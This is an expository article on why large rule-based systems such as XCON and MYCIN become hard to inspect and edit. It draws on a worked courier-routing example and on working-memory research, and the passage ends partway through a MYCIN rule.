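# Human cognitive limits and large rule-based models: why readable rules become hard to inspect and edit

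## Rule bases, and how much a person can hold in mind

A rule-based model is a program or written decision procedure whose knowledge is expressed as rules, such as "if these conditions hold, then conclude or do this". The full set of rules that a system applies is its rule base. Rules became prominent in artificial intelligence in the 1970s with expert systems, which reproduce specialist judgement by applying a rule base to the facts of a case. They are still widely used. Network administrators write them to control which traffic a firewall blocks, and machine-learning researchers have methods for extracting them from data. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, count rule-based models among three major families that people can interpret by design. The other two are models that give each input feature an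 importance and models that compare a new case with known examples.

Rules are attractive because people can read them. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) reprints one from MYCIN, a medical expert system from Stanford University. Paraphrased, the rule is that if the patient has a primary infection of the bloodstream, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, the evidence suggests, with a strength of 0.7 out of 1, that the organism is bacteroides. A doctor who has never programmed can agree or disagree with that. In teaching slides on knowledge representation, Brachman and Levesque (2005) list this transparency among the claimed advantages of rules, along with modularity, the idea that each rule acts independently of the others.

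People responsible for hundreds or thousands of rules often could not predict what the whole system would do, or how changing a line would affect it. Jacob and Froscher (1990), in *A software engineering methodology for rule-based systems*, described the expert systems of their day as typically hard to change after they were first built. This is partly because rules interact, and partly because a person can relate only a few things at once.

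### How a program applies its rules

Suppose a courier company chooses a route for each parcel with four rules:

1. If the parcel weighs more than 20 kg, then it is bulky.
2. If the parcel is bulky, then it goes by road.
3. If the parcel contains medicine, then it is urgent.
4. If the parcel is urgent, then it goes by air.

"Bulky" and "urgent" are intermediate concepts: named conditions, defined from simpler ones, that other rules can then use. The program that applies the rules is the inference engine. It keeps a fact store, which is a list of the facts about the current case. (Older papers call this list "working memory", which invites confusion with the human faculty of the same name.)

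In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts. For a 30 kg box of books, rule 1 matches, so the engine adds "bulky" to the fact store. Now rule 2 matches, and the engine adds "goes by road". It repeats this cycle of matching, choosing and acting until no rule can add a new fact. Backward chaining starts from a question instead. To find out whether the box goes by road, the engine looks for rules with that conclusion and finds rule 2. Rule 2 depends on whether the box is bulky, so the engine finds rule 1 and checks the weight. It never checks for medicine, because no rule that leads to "road" depends on it.

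A 30 kg crate of medicine is both bulky and urgent, so rules 2 and 4 give it different routes. The engine needs a policy for choosing among rules that match at once, which programmers call conflict resolution. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *production system*, common policies are to choose the more specific rule, the rule that uses the most recent facts, or the rule that comes first in an explicit order. Suppose the courier's program first works out everything it can about the kind of parcel, then applies the matching route rule with the lowest number. The crate goes by road, which is reasonable if the aircraft has no room for bulky freight.

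Such policies do not matter if the data and the rules are reliable, the facts do not change with time, and the engine never has to withdraw a conclusion. Stefik and colleagues explain that the engine can then fire the applicable rules in any order, but they add that most real tasks do not meet these requirements.

### A sensible fifth rule

Curtain rails and fishing rods jam the conveyor at the airport, and the four rules give such light parcels no route at all. A manager adds a rule:

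5. If the parcel is longer than 120 cm, then it is bulky.

The new rule is short and sends curtain rails by road, as the manager wanted, but it also stops some medicine from going by air. Before the edit, a box of medicine weighing 8 kg and measuring 130 cm matched only one route rule, rule 4, and went by air. Rule 5 now makes the box bulky, so it also matches rule 2, which takes precedence because it has the lower number. Rule 4 hasn't changed, and rule 5 doesn't mention medicine or aircraft.

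| Over 20 kg | Over 120 cm | Medicine | Route under rules 1–4 | Route under rules 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | either | either | road | road |
| no | yes | yes | air | road |
| no | yes | no | none | road |
| no | no | yes | air | air |
| no | no | no | none | none |

This is a rule interaction, meaning that adding or changing one rule alters when another applies or what it leads to. Here rule 5 affects rule 4 through rule 2, but the effect also depends on the engine. With the same printed rules, an engine that fired the lowest-numbered matching rule at each step and stopped once it had a route would have fired rule 3 and then rule 4, sending the box by air before rule 5 was used.

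Georgeff (1979), in *A Framework for Control in Production Systems*, traced both the strength and the weakness of production systems to the fact that rules never call each other directly. A rule can only change the stored facts, which may or may not trigger another rule. This lets a programmer add or remove a rule without breaking the program, but, Georgeff wrote, it also makes the flow of behaviour hard to analyse. Modularity in this sense ensures only that the program will still run after an edit, not that the old rules will still produce the same results.

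### Four tasks that pass for one

The courier's rules show that "understanding the model" involves at least four separate tasks, though people speak of it as a single ability.

*Simulating one case.* Simulation means working out by hand what the model will output for a given case. For the 8 kg box, a reader goes through the rules, notes "urgent" and "bulky", sees two candidate routes and applies the tie-break. Researchers in interpretable machine learning call a model simulatable if a person can do this within a reasonable time. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, treat simulatability as one of three dimensions of interpretability. The others are decomposability, roughly whether each part of the model has its own meaning, and algorithmic transparency, whether people can follow the procedure that produced the model. They class decision trees under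 simulatability. Their benchmark ran sixteen methods on 216 datasets, far too many combinations for human testing, so they used structural stand-ins such as tree size. A small tree is probably easier to simulate than a big one, but counting its parts doesn't measure whether a reader can actually simulate it or do the other three jobs.

*Finding the rule responsible for an output.* A customer asks why the medicine came by road. If the engine keeps a log, it shows that rules 3, 5 and 2 fired. The log is accurate but doesn't fully explain why the medicine did not go by air, because it omits rule 4, which matched but was not selected to fire.

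To predict the effect of adding rule 5, the manager would have had to find out which rules use "bulky", what those rules conclude, and which other rules compete with those conclusions. A search for "bulky" finds rules 1 and 2 but not rule 4, the one whose result changed.

*Whole-model inspection* means judging how the model behaves across all cases, rather than following one case. A reader can use the table to check whether medicine ever goes by road and whether every parcel gets a route. The table shows that a light, short, ordinary parcel, presumably the most common kind, gets no route. Each rule in the list is acceptable on its own, so checking the rules one at a time won't reveal that one is missing. Three yes-or-no conditions produce only eight combinations, so here a person can write them all out. Each further condition doubles the number, and twenty conditions produce 1,048,576.

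Success at simulation is therefore weak evidence of success at the other tasks. A person could trace a hundred parcels through the courier's rules without a mistake and still fail to predict what rule 5 would do.

### Sets, lists and trees

Much of the research on readable models concerns flatter arrangements, in which rules lead straight from the facts of a case to an output instead of chaining through intermediate concepts. How the rules are arranged affects which of the four jobs is easy.

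The rules in a decision set are independent, so a reader can judge each one without looking at the others. The courier's policy becomes three rules: parcels over 20 kg go by road; parcels over 120 cm go by road; medicine that is neither over 20 kg nor over 120 cm goes by air. The medicine rule has to repeat the other rules' conditions as exceptions, and anyone who adds a new reason for sending parcels by road has to remember to add it there too. If the writer leaves the exceptions out, two rules can match the same parcel with different outputs, and the set still needs a tie-break.

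A decision list has a fixed order, and the first rule that matches decides the outcome. For example, anything over 20 kg goes by road; otherwise, anything over 120 cm goes by road; otherwise, medicine goes by air; and everything else goes by ordinary post. The list is compact, and its last rule closes the gap that the table exposed. But the third rule now sends medicine by air only when neither rule above it applies. The 300th rule in a long list has 299 unstated exceptions, and adding a rule near the top can change when all the rules below it apply.

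A decision tree arranges the rules as branching questions, such as whether a parcel is over 20 kg and, if not, whether it is over 120 cm. Each parcel follows one path, so a person working out how a parcel will be sent can ignore every other branch. Finding all the circumstances in which a parcel goes by road takes more work, because "road" may be at the end of many branches. Replacing a question near the root changes which parcels reach every branch below it.

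### Counting the possible interactions

If any rule might interact with any other, a careful editor has a lot of pairs to consider. Each of *n* rules can pair with *n* − 1 others, and halving the product avoids counting each pair twice:

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Ten rules make 45 pairs. MYCIN had about 500 rules, according to Brachman and Levesque, and 500 rules make 124,750 pairs. XCON, a program for configuring computer orders, once reached 6,200 rules, which make about 19.2 million pairs. Ten times as many rules means roughly a hundred times as many pairs. Counting pairs also misses problems that involve more than two rules. The trouble with the medicine needed three, and 500 rules contain more than 20.7 million groups of three.

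Most of these pairs never interact. A MYCIN rule about the site of a culture and another about an unrelated drug may share no facts and have no chain of other rules connecting them. The number of rules limits how many pairs can interact, but the actual number also depends on how many others each rule interacts with. If each rule in a base of 500 interacts with four others on average, there are 1,000 interacting pairs, under one per cent of the total. A base of only 50 rules has more interacting pairs, 1,225, if every rule can affect every other, perhaps because all of them adjust the same risk score and later ones test its value.

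The density of interactions would burden editors less if they knew which rules interact. In a sparse base of 500 rules, the editor has to find 1,000 interacting pairs among 124,750 possible pairs, and the text of the rules does not mark them. To address this, Jacob and Froscher presented an algorithm that sorts rules into groups and draws attention to the facts that carry information between groups. The hope is that an editor working in one group can leave most of the others unread. Stefik and colleagues observed a related difficulty in large designs, where designers forget the reasons for some of their decisions and find it hard to judge what a change to one part will do, especially when different people have designed the parts.

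### Seven, four, and chunks

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at one time. The best-known estimate of its size comes from the psychologist George Miller's paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which reviewed experiments where people heard a list once and repeated it back. For many kinds of material, they could repeat about seven items.

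Miller's more useful conclusion is that the limit on memory applies to chunks, groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one unit, and hardly depends on how much information each chunk contains. If the limit were a fixed number of bits, people who can recall seven decimal digits, or about 23 bits, could recall only two or three random English words, which carry about ten bits each. When Hayes read out lists at one item per second, people recalled about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable words, a much smaller drop than a fixed limit in bits would produce.

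Training can increase how much a person holds in mind. The eighteen digits 101000100111001110 are too many for most people to remember. Grouped in threes, with each triplet renamed as a number from 0 to 7, they become 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6, which is easy to remember. Miller described a demonstration by Sidney Smith, who taught such codes to 20 people in five or ten minutes. Everyone's span for binary digits rose, though by less than expected from the arithmetic, apparently because the translation was not yet automatic. Smith then drilled himself until it was, and could repeat about 40 binary digits after one hearing. He still remembered about a dozen chunks, as he did with ordinary digits from 0 to 7, but each chunk now held more binary digits.

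Miller found the number seven from his title in several unrelated kinds of task, but he warned against treating these results as one underlying limit. He suspected that the repeated sevens were "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Later work has mostly favoured a smaller figure. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, gathered evidence from many procedures and put the limit at three to five chunks, about four on average. Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with anything else in mind. A listener who recognises four American organisations in the letters F-B-I-C-B-S-I-B-M-I-R-S has four chunks to hold instead of twelve. Because such grouping obscures the limit, Cowan relied on studies that prevented it by presenting more items than people could rehearse, or by having them repeat one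 word throughout the list.

The figure remains in dispute. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that time, not number, limits short-term memory and that no general limit exists. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024), Pascual-Leone argued that Cowan had counted only factual knowledge and left out the attention people use to activate procedures; including it would bring the total closer to seven. Cowan replied that the tasks behind the higher estimate gave people enough time to rehearse and group items. A person applying rules by hand must hold facts and carry out steps at the same time, so neither estimate applies directly to that work.

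When people have more to hold in mind, they seem to lose track of where each item belongs more than they forget the items themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word chosen at random. Errors increased with the length of the list, but most were mix-ups with other words from the same list, and people very rarely chose a word that had not been on it. The study did not involve reading rules, but someone reading rules could make a similar mistake. They might remember that one rule makes parcels bulky and another makes them urgent, but confuse which condition leads to which.

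### Relating several variables at once

Working out how rules combine is a different task from remembering a list. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, came closer to measuring it by testing how well people interpret statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. For example, people may prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference may be stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake. A third variable can change the size of that difference, and a fourth can change the effect of the third. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading such data. For each problem, they completed a partial verbal description to match a bar graph.

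The researchers designed the problems so that harder ones did not simply contain more to read. For example, they compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions. Both conditions used eight bars and a similar amount of text, but the three-way interaction required a person to consider more of it together. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Confidence fell too, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release on the study. In University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford relayed one remark about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

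The study tested thirty people on one type of puzzle, which is a narrow base for a claim about the human mind in general. The result also describes people working with unfamiliar material. The researchers invented their data because people who know a subject break a problem into familiar units without noticing. The press release gives the example of a baker, for whom creaming the butter, sugar and egg together is one step. Miller's example was a telegraph operator, who at first hears single dots and dashes, then letters, then words, and eventually whole phrases.

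This is how experts exceed the laboratory figures in their own field. An experienced depot manager may take in "bulky" as a single idea that includes the van, the loading bay and the kinds of goods that usually end up there. A newcomer who inherits the rule base has to look up what the word covers. The expert's advantage comes from learning, so a successor does not inherit it, and it may not extend to a neighbouring part of the same rule base that somebody else wrote.

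### Why there is no maximum number of rules

None of these studies shows that people can understand only four or seven rules, partly because a rule can be more than one chunk. The MYCIN rule about bacteroides, for example, has three conditions, a conclusion and a strength, which could be five chunks for a layman and one for a specialist in infections.

Researchers also measure memory spans with tasks in which the material is gone by the time people answer. Cowan excludes procedures in which a display stays visible during recall, because people can then empty their memory and refill it from the display. A rule base on paper or on a screen stays visible too. A reader who forgets rule 1 can reread it, and can write "bulky" and "urgent" in the margin.

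Looking again does not remove every difficulty, and an earlier theory explains why. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed that the load of a task depends on how many interacting variables a person must represent in parallel at its hardest step, and much less on the number of steps. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each one puts almost no load on the mind. They contrast this with a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if the fifth day after the day before yesterday is a Friday, what day is tomorrow? (It is Wednesday.) The question fits on one line and stays in view, and everyone knows the days of the week, but most people still struggle because the pieces mean little until they have related several of them to each other.

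By this account, a person could check a thousand independent rules, each against its own piece of evidence, and find the work tedious but never hard. The same person might be unable to check a dozen rules if the effect of each depended on four or five others. The difficulty comes from how much a reader must relate at once, which depends on the task and the arrangement of the rules as well as their number.

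Halford, Wilson and Phillips describe two ways around the limit. The first is segmentation, where people break a task into smaller steps and handle them one after another. Forward chaining by hand is an example, which helps explain why simulating one case is usually the easiest of the four jobs. The second is conceptual chunking, where people collapse several variables into one but lose sight of the relations between them. An intermediate concept does the same for a reader of rules. "Bulky" lets someone read rule 2 without thinking about kilograms or centimetres, but it also let the manager widen the word's meaning in rule 5 without seeing that a medicine route depended on the narrower one.

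Segmentation takes time, which becomes a limit of its own in a large rule base. An editor who spent ten seconds on each pair of rules would need almost 350 hours to check all the pairs in a base of 500 rules, and more than 26 years of 2,000 working hours each for 6,200 rules. A computer can find the rules that share a fact far faster, but a person still has to judge whether the company wants each resulting change in a parcel's route.

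## XCON: thousands of rules for configuring computers

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, let its customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors checked the orders and wrote assembly instructions, a step that had become a bottleneck, according to Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984). In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on R1, the program that took over this job. Digital later renamed it XCON.

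R1 read a customer's order, added whatever was missing and drew diagrams showing technicians where each of the 90 or so components belonged. It first handled the VAX-11/780, for which McDermott (1980) counted 420 components, each with about eight relevant properties, such as voltage. Much of what experienced staff knew about combining them had never been written down.

In late 1979 Digital tested XCON on 50 recent orders. Six experts spent about 58 hours checking the results and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix (McDermott, *The Formative Years*, 1981). Digital began using the program regularly in January 1980. By 1986 it was configuring more than 97 per cent of orders for VAX-11 systems, according to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986).

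The experts judged R1 by its diagrams, one order at a time, without needing to read its rules. Simulating an order by hand would have been far more work, since McDermott estimated that a typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each.

### A rule for one disk drive

University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of course notes, gives an English version of one XCON rule, with comments on each condition. The rule puts a type of disk drive, the RL02, into a cabinet. A bus is a shared connection between parts of the computer, and this machine has more than one kind, including the "unibus" and the "idc bus". In paraphrase, the rule applies if:

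1. the current step is mounting options in containers;
2. the computer is not one of five listed models;
3. no drive on the idc bus is still waiting for a place;
4. an RL02 drive needs a place in a cabinet, has a controller on the unibus and is the first one assigned;
5. no other waiting RL02 has a controller closer to the processor;
6. the drive needs a cable to a controller;
7. the drive has no connections yet;
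8. its assigned controller is on the unibus;
9. the controller needs a cable that suits the drive;
10. the controller has no connection to any drive yet;
11. no unibus cabinet has a free disk space;
12. the program has a capacity description for a disk cabinet other than model H9643;
13. a disk cabinet is still waiting to be configured;
14. the top space for a disk is free.

The program then marks the drive as configured and the top space as used, records the drive's connection and position, and labels it on the diagrams.

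An engineer can read every line, but about six of the fourteen conditions mainly control when the rule fires. Condition 1 limits it to one step of the process. Conditions 3, 5 and 11 make it wait until other drives have their places and other spaces are full, and conditions 7 and 10 check that its work is still to be done. Condition 3 holds the rule back until all the drives on the other bus are in place, but this is explained only in the comment, and the condition itself reads like a statement about hardware. A maintainer might decide that an RL02 on the unibus has nothing to do with the idc bus and delete the condition, which could let this drive take a space that another one needed.

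### From 250 rules to more than 10,000

McDermott was optimistic at first, writing in 1980 that it was "quite easy" to refine and extend the knowledge of a system built this way. The April 1979 prototype had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. Five months later it had about 750, because the experts kept finding special situations that the first rules did not cover. McDermott was surprised that handling these exceptions took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

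XCON kept growing for the rest of the decade. The table's counts for 1980 to 1983 come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history that draws on *R1 Revisited*, Bachant and McDermott's 1984 account of the program's first four years in use. The 1987 count is from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), and the last is from Stefik's (1995) textbook on knowledge systems.

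| Date | Rules | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| End of 1980 | about 850 | KubeDojo |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |
| 1989 | about 17,500 | Stefik |

The jump at the end is suspicious because the larger figure may cover more than XCON. The last two counts both go back to *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989), which describes a group of configuration programs.

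New products explain only part of the growth. Bobrow and colleagues classified about 2,500 rules that Digital had added by the mid-1980s. About 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and another 15 per cent extended the program to tasks such as planning cable and floor layouts. Almost half refined what it already did.

### Why a working program became hard to change

According to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987 but was becoming steadily harder to change. An example with an invented disk drive, but with the difficulties of the real system, shows how both could be true. Suppose Digital announces a new drive that has to sit at the bottom of a cabinet, and a maintainer has to update XCON to handle it.

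She first has to find the rules that choose a drive's position. The 3,300 rules of 1983 were divided into 321 subtasks, averaging about ten rules each, but a subtask did not necessarily correspond to one kind of decision, so the grouping may not narrow her search much. According to Stefik, programmers had spread the choice of a container for a part, or a location inside it, across many rules and sometimes duplicated it. If she changes one copy of the decision and misses another, the new drive will go in the right place in some orders and the wrong place in others.

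A maintainer also has to work out what each rule is for. In XCON, a condition might describe the hardware, make a rule wait its turn or stop it from firing twice, and all three kinds were written the same way. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) cites the 1987 assessment of XCON and names poorly specified functions and roles as one of the main difficulties in maintaining large rule bases. Maintainers of the medical system MYCIN had a similar problem, because its rules left strategy unstated.

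The order of events is also hard to see. Two XCON rules in Stefik's textbook deal with power supplies. They share their first five conditions: the program is assigning a power supply, an adapter is in a cabinet, the adapter's position is known, there is room for a supply there, and a supply is available. If no regulator of the right type is available, one rule adds one to the order. If one is available, the other rule puts it in the cabinet with the power supply. The first rule changes the fact store, which lets the second one fire. Together they get the missing regulator and then install both parts, but neither rule contains this two-step procedure. A maintainer who reads only the second rule cannot tell where the regulator came from.

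To choose among rules that matched at once, R1 relied heavily on what McDermott called the special case strategy: if one rule matched all the facts that another matched and at least one more, the engine fired the one that matched more facts. Someone adding an exception could therefore leave the general rule unchanged. But the general rule then applied only when no exception matched, and its text did not list the exceptions. A reader had to work out the rules' priorities by comparing their conditions, whereas a decision list prints its rules in order of priority.

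A small edit to one rule can change whether another fires. Suppose the general rule for placing drives matches three facts: the current step, a waiting drive and a free space. The maintainer's special rule matches those and a fourth, that the drive must go at the bottom, so the special case strategy selects it over the general rule. Later a colleague makes the general rule safer by also requiring a known controller. Each rule now matches a fact that the other does not, so the special case strategy no longer ranks them. The engine falls back on its other policies and may place the new drive at the top of the cabinet, even though the special rule has not changed.

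XCON worked in six stages. The first dealt with missing or mismatched parts, and the last dealt with cables, whose lengths depended on the floor plan. The stages had a fixed order, but the order of the subtasks within them depended on the customer's system. Early subtasks also checked for conflicts with later ones so that the program would not have to undo its work. Stefik says XCON was hard to maintain largely because of these long-range interactions and the conditional subtasks that programmers wrote to anticipate them.

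Placing a multiplexer, a communications part, is a good example. It goes into a slot in a box, but it also needs panel space on the cabinet that holds the box. If the panel is full, McDermott explained, the configurer must either depart from the best sequence of parts or move all the remaining parts to other cabinets, which may mean adding a cabinet to the order. A maintainer who changes how drives use cabinets therefore also has to consider other parts, such as multiplexers.

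A maintainer also had to work while other people were changing the rules. About half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or some twelve every working day. Two edits could conflict, and checking all 19 million pairs of rules was never feasible. Experienced maintainers cope with a large rule base by learning parts of it as chunks, but this knowledge goes out of date when the rules change so fast.

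### What RIME asked programmers to write down

Digital responded by rewriting the program in a new rule language called RIME. Stefik describes two main ideas behind RIME, citing *The Taming of R1* (van de Brug, Bachant and McDermott, 1986) among his sources.

The first, "deliberate decision making", divides configuration into small named subtasks, such as selecting a device, selecting a container for it and selecting a location in that container. Each subtask has one explicit representation instead of being scattered through the rules. The second, "propose-and-apply", gives every subtask the same sequence of steps. Some rules propose actions, others eliminate the less desirable ones, and the program then selects one of the remaining actions and carries it out.

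The labels help the maintainer with the new drive find both the decision she needs to change and the step where her rule belongs, which the old rules left unclear. She wants to change how a location in a container is selected, and the reason to avoid the upper spaces belongs in the step that eliminates candidates. She can put off reading the rules that choose cabinets or update the diagrams, provided that her colleagues have put their own rules in the right places. If 6,200 rules were spread evenly over 300 subtasks with four steps each, she would have about five rules to read. Digital's rules were surely not spread so evenly, but the arithmetic shows why programmers thought labels could help without reducing the number of rules.

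Long-range interactions remained under RIME, since a large drive still took space that another part might need later. But RIME made looking ahead a recognisable part of each subtask, separate from making the choice and carrying it out, so a maintainer knew where to look for the check. In the old version, the same check could be one of fourteen conditions.

Writing everything down also required people to know what the program was doing. After XCON had been in daily use for eight years, Bachant (1988), one of its developers, observed in *RIME* that Digital understood the program's task at one level, since it ran well every day, but that this understanding seemed incomplete for designing a tool to collect new knowledge for it. She presented RIME as groundwork for such a tool.

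### The assessment of 1987 and what came after

Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version while Digital was still writing it. Their account of the old system draws on seven years of experience, in which the system grew, about half its rules changed each year, and it gave satisfactory results but became harder to change. They described RIME's "potential" to make maintenance easier, but this was a prediction, because the new version was unfinished and had no maintenance history. Bachant, one of the three authors, had also worked on RIME.

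For a direct test, researchers would have given comparable maintainers the same changes to make in one version or the other, then counted the hours they took and the errors they introduced elsewhere. This would have been expensive because each maintainer would have needed long training in that version.

Digital went on expanding its configuration programs. Stefik, using figures from Barker and O'Connor, reports that they had more than 31,000 component descriptions by 1989 and that about 40 per cent of the knowledge base changed each year. Forty per cent of 17,500 rules is 7,000 a year, more than twice the 3,100 implied by the 1987 figures, so Digital's staff were clearly still able to change the rules. But the two totals may cover different sets of programs, and they don't show how many people made the changes or how long each one took. Digital may have made the work easier, or just paid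 for more of it. The University of Auckland reports that Digital put XCON's savings at about $40 million a year, so the company could afford the extra work.

### Taking the product out of the rules

AT&T had a similar problem with orders for switching and transmission equipment. Its developers knew about XCON's troubles and chose a different design for their program, PROSE, which Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues described in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993). PROSE kept its product knowledge mostly as descriptions of valid products, with no instructions about when to perform each step.

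One shelf in a telephone system, for instance, has seven slots for two types of circuit pack, one that carries signals and one that monitors them. PROSE stores this limit as a formula in which the number of signal packs is at most seven minus the number of monitoring packs. Unlike the rule for the RL02 drive, the formula needs no condition about the current step or about which packs still have to be placed. PROSE can use it to generate an order or to check a customer's order. If engineers redesign the shelf with eight slots, a maintainer changes the seven to an eight.

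PROSE still used simple rules to add consequences to a description, but its language, C-Classic, also checked for contradictions and often caught inconsistent definitions before the program ran. Wright and colleagues found that product experts could follow the descriptions with little help, and that inspection sessions with them cleared up misunderstandings about the products. These sessions came much closer to inspecting the whole model than Digital's experts did when they checked the diagrams for 50 orders.

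These are the developers' own impressions. The developers did not compare the time or errors of edits in PROSE with those in a rule-based version. The products were also smaller than Digital's range. The first, a switching system with up to nine frames of equipment, had perhaps 100,000 possible configurations, which a few constraints can describe without listing them all. XCON had to arrange parts in an order that saved space without harming performance, and it is less clear how much of that work could be written as formulas.

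Yen and colleagues kept the rules but separated what a rule does from how the program does it. In CLASP, their experimental system, a rule can only call a named operation, and separate "methods" attached to that operation contain the details. In one of their examples, a rule displays a car's status when the driver opens the door. One method shows a warning if a tyre is low, and another shows one if the brake fluid is low. A programmer who wants a battery warning can add a method to the same operation without changing the rule.

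Each operation in CLASP also has a stated policy for choosing among its methods. The status display runs every warning that applies, while another operation might run only the most specific method. These policies make explicit the kind of choice that XCON's engine made by a general policy. Even so, a reader can't always tell unaided which method will run. One method may be about a person with a child who is a college graduate, and another about a "successful father" with a daughter. CLASP can rank the second as more specific because the definition of a successful father, given elsewhere, requires all his children to be graduates. The program makes that comparison reliably, but someone reading the two methods could easily miss it. Yen and colleagues argued for their design with small examples, not with a rule base of XCON's size or a trial with maintainers.

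### Fast change, poor discipline or limited memory?

Factors other than human memory could explain most of this. Digital rewrote half of a large program every year, which would be expensive in any language. Its first maintenance group was also untrained. According to Polit, most members were not experts in artificial intelligence, and none knew OPS4, the language of the rules. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over some 1,000 rules. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Bobrow and colleagues count three earlier attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs, which failed at least partly because their programmers found it hard to understand how the pieces interacted.

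The objection is right about the first years, but lack of training does not explain the later difficulty well. The group learned the language and expanded XCON to 2,500 rules, with results that Polit judged far superior to the original, but changes still became harder to make. Fast change alone does not explain this either, since Wright and colleagues reported that some AT&T products changed almost as fast as XCON's rules and that PROSE remained manageable. The comparison is loose, because the two companies' products differed in size and in how programmers described them, but it suggests that the difficulty of a change depends heavily on how much else a maintainer must understand to make it.

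Another weakness of the objection is that discipline and memory are connected. Naming subtasks, keeping each decision in one place and stating each rule's purpose are ordinary good practice in software. They help because they let a person consider a few rules at a time, and a maintainer with unlimited memory would need them much less. But these practices also reduce searching and help colleagues coordinate, so their usefulness does not prove that working memory was the bottleneck.

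XCON's history is better evidence of a limit on how much one person can learn and keep up to date over months than of the limit on working memory, which holds about four chunks at once. Wright and colleagues say that Digital divided XCON's rules into modules partly because the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, and that the division let maintainers specialise. The special case strategy and the long-range interactions probably strained working memory as well, because a maintainer had to relate several rules to predict one result. But this is an inference from the way the rules were built, and no one measured it in the maintainers.

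## MYCIN: medical rules whose reasons were not written down

MYCIN's rules were far fewer and shorter than XCON's, but people had the same trouble telling what a condition in a rule was for. The program advised doctors on treating infections. It used their answers to questions about the patient and about cultures of blood or spinal fluid to work out which organisms were probably responsible, and then recommended antibiotics. The conclusions of its rules had weights of up to 1, because the evidence was rarely conclusive.

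Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, puts MYCIN's rule base at 400 rules in about 1980, and Brachman and Levesque give about 500. Earlier sizes are harder to establish because the rule numbers are labels, not counts. A rule added in a 1974 example was number 200, one added in December 1975 was number 383, and the numbers later passed 570.

### Asking the program why

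MYCIN used backward chaining, so it asked a question when a rule it was trying needed the answer. The doctor could type WHY instead of answering. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a session in which MYCIN is trying to identify an organism. Its fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

When MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor can type WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, which is that the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints rule 37, under which these facts, together with an infection caught outside hospital, are strong evidence (0.8) that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that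 includes *E. coli*. A second WHY displays the rule that uses the category to find the organism's identity. Typing HOW shows how MYCIN established a fact. For the organism's ability to grow with or without oxygen, it cites rule 27, and for the stain result, it cites the doctor's answer to question 11.

To produce these answers, MYCIN recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including the condition on which a rule failed. Unlike the courier's log, this record could therefore show why the program had not reached a conclusion. A doctor could use it to catch a mistaken fact or find the rule responsible for a bad conclusion without simulating the case by hand.

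But the record covered only one patient, so it was little help in inspecting the whole model. MYCIN also answered WHY only by naming the rule that needed the information. Clancey (1983) reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, had noted that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer the question in its other senses. A doctor might want to know why the rule was correct, or why MYCIN was asking now rather than later.

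### A student with a good reason

These gaps became obvious when William Clancey tried to teach medical students from the rules. His program GUIDON, working by early 1979, discussed a case with a student and compared the student's reasoning with MYCIN's. GUIDON had about 200 rules of its own for conducting the discussion.

In one session, the student suggested the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. This surprised Clancey, because MYCIN had a rule linking that organism to patients between 15 and 55. But the rule had other conditions that MYCIN had not yet settled, so MYCIN had drawn no conclusion for GUIDON to compare with the student's. GUIDON would therefore have rejected any other reason too.

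The rule did not distinguish age, which was the evidence, from the other conditions, which were preliminaries. The student had also thought of *Neisseria* after hearing a few suggestive facts, as doctors do, but MYCIN tested for it only after working through infection, meningitis and bacterial meningitis in turn.

### Five conditions, one piece of evidence

Clancey took several rules apart to see what each condition was doing. One of them, rule 535, applies if:

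1. the infection that needs treatment is meningitis;
2. only circumstantial evidence is available;
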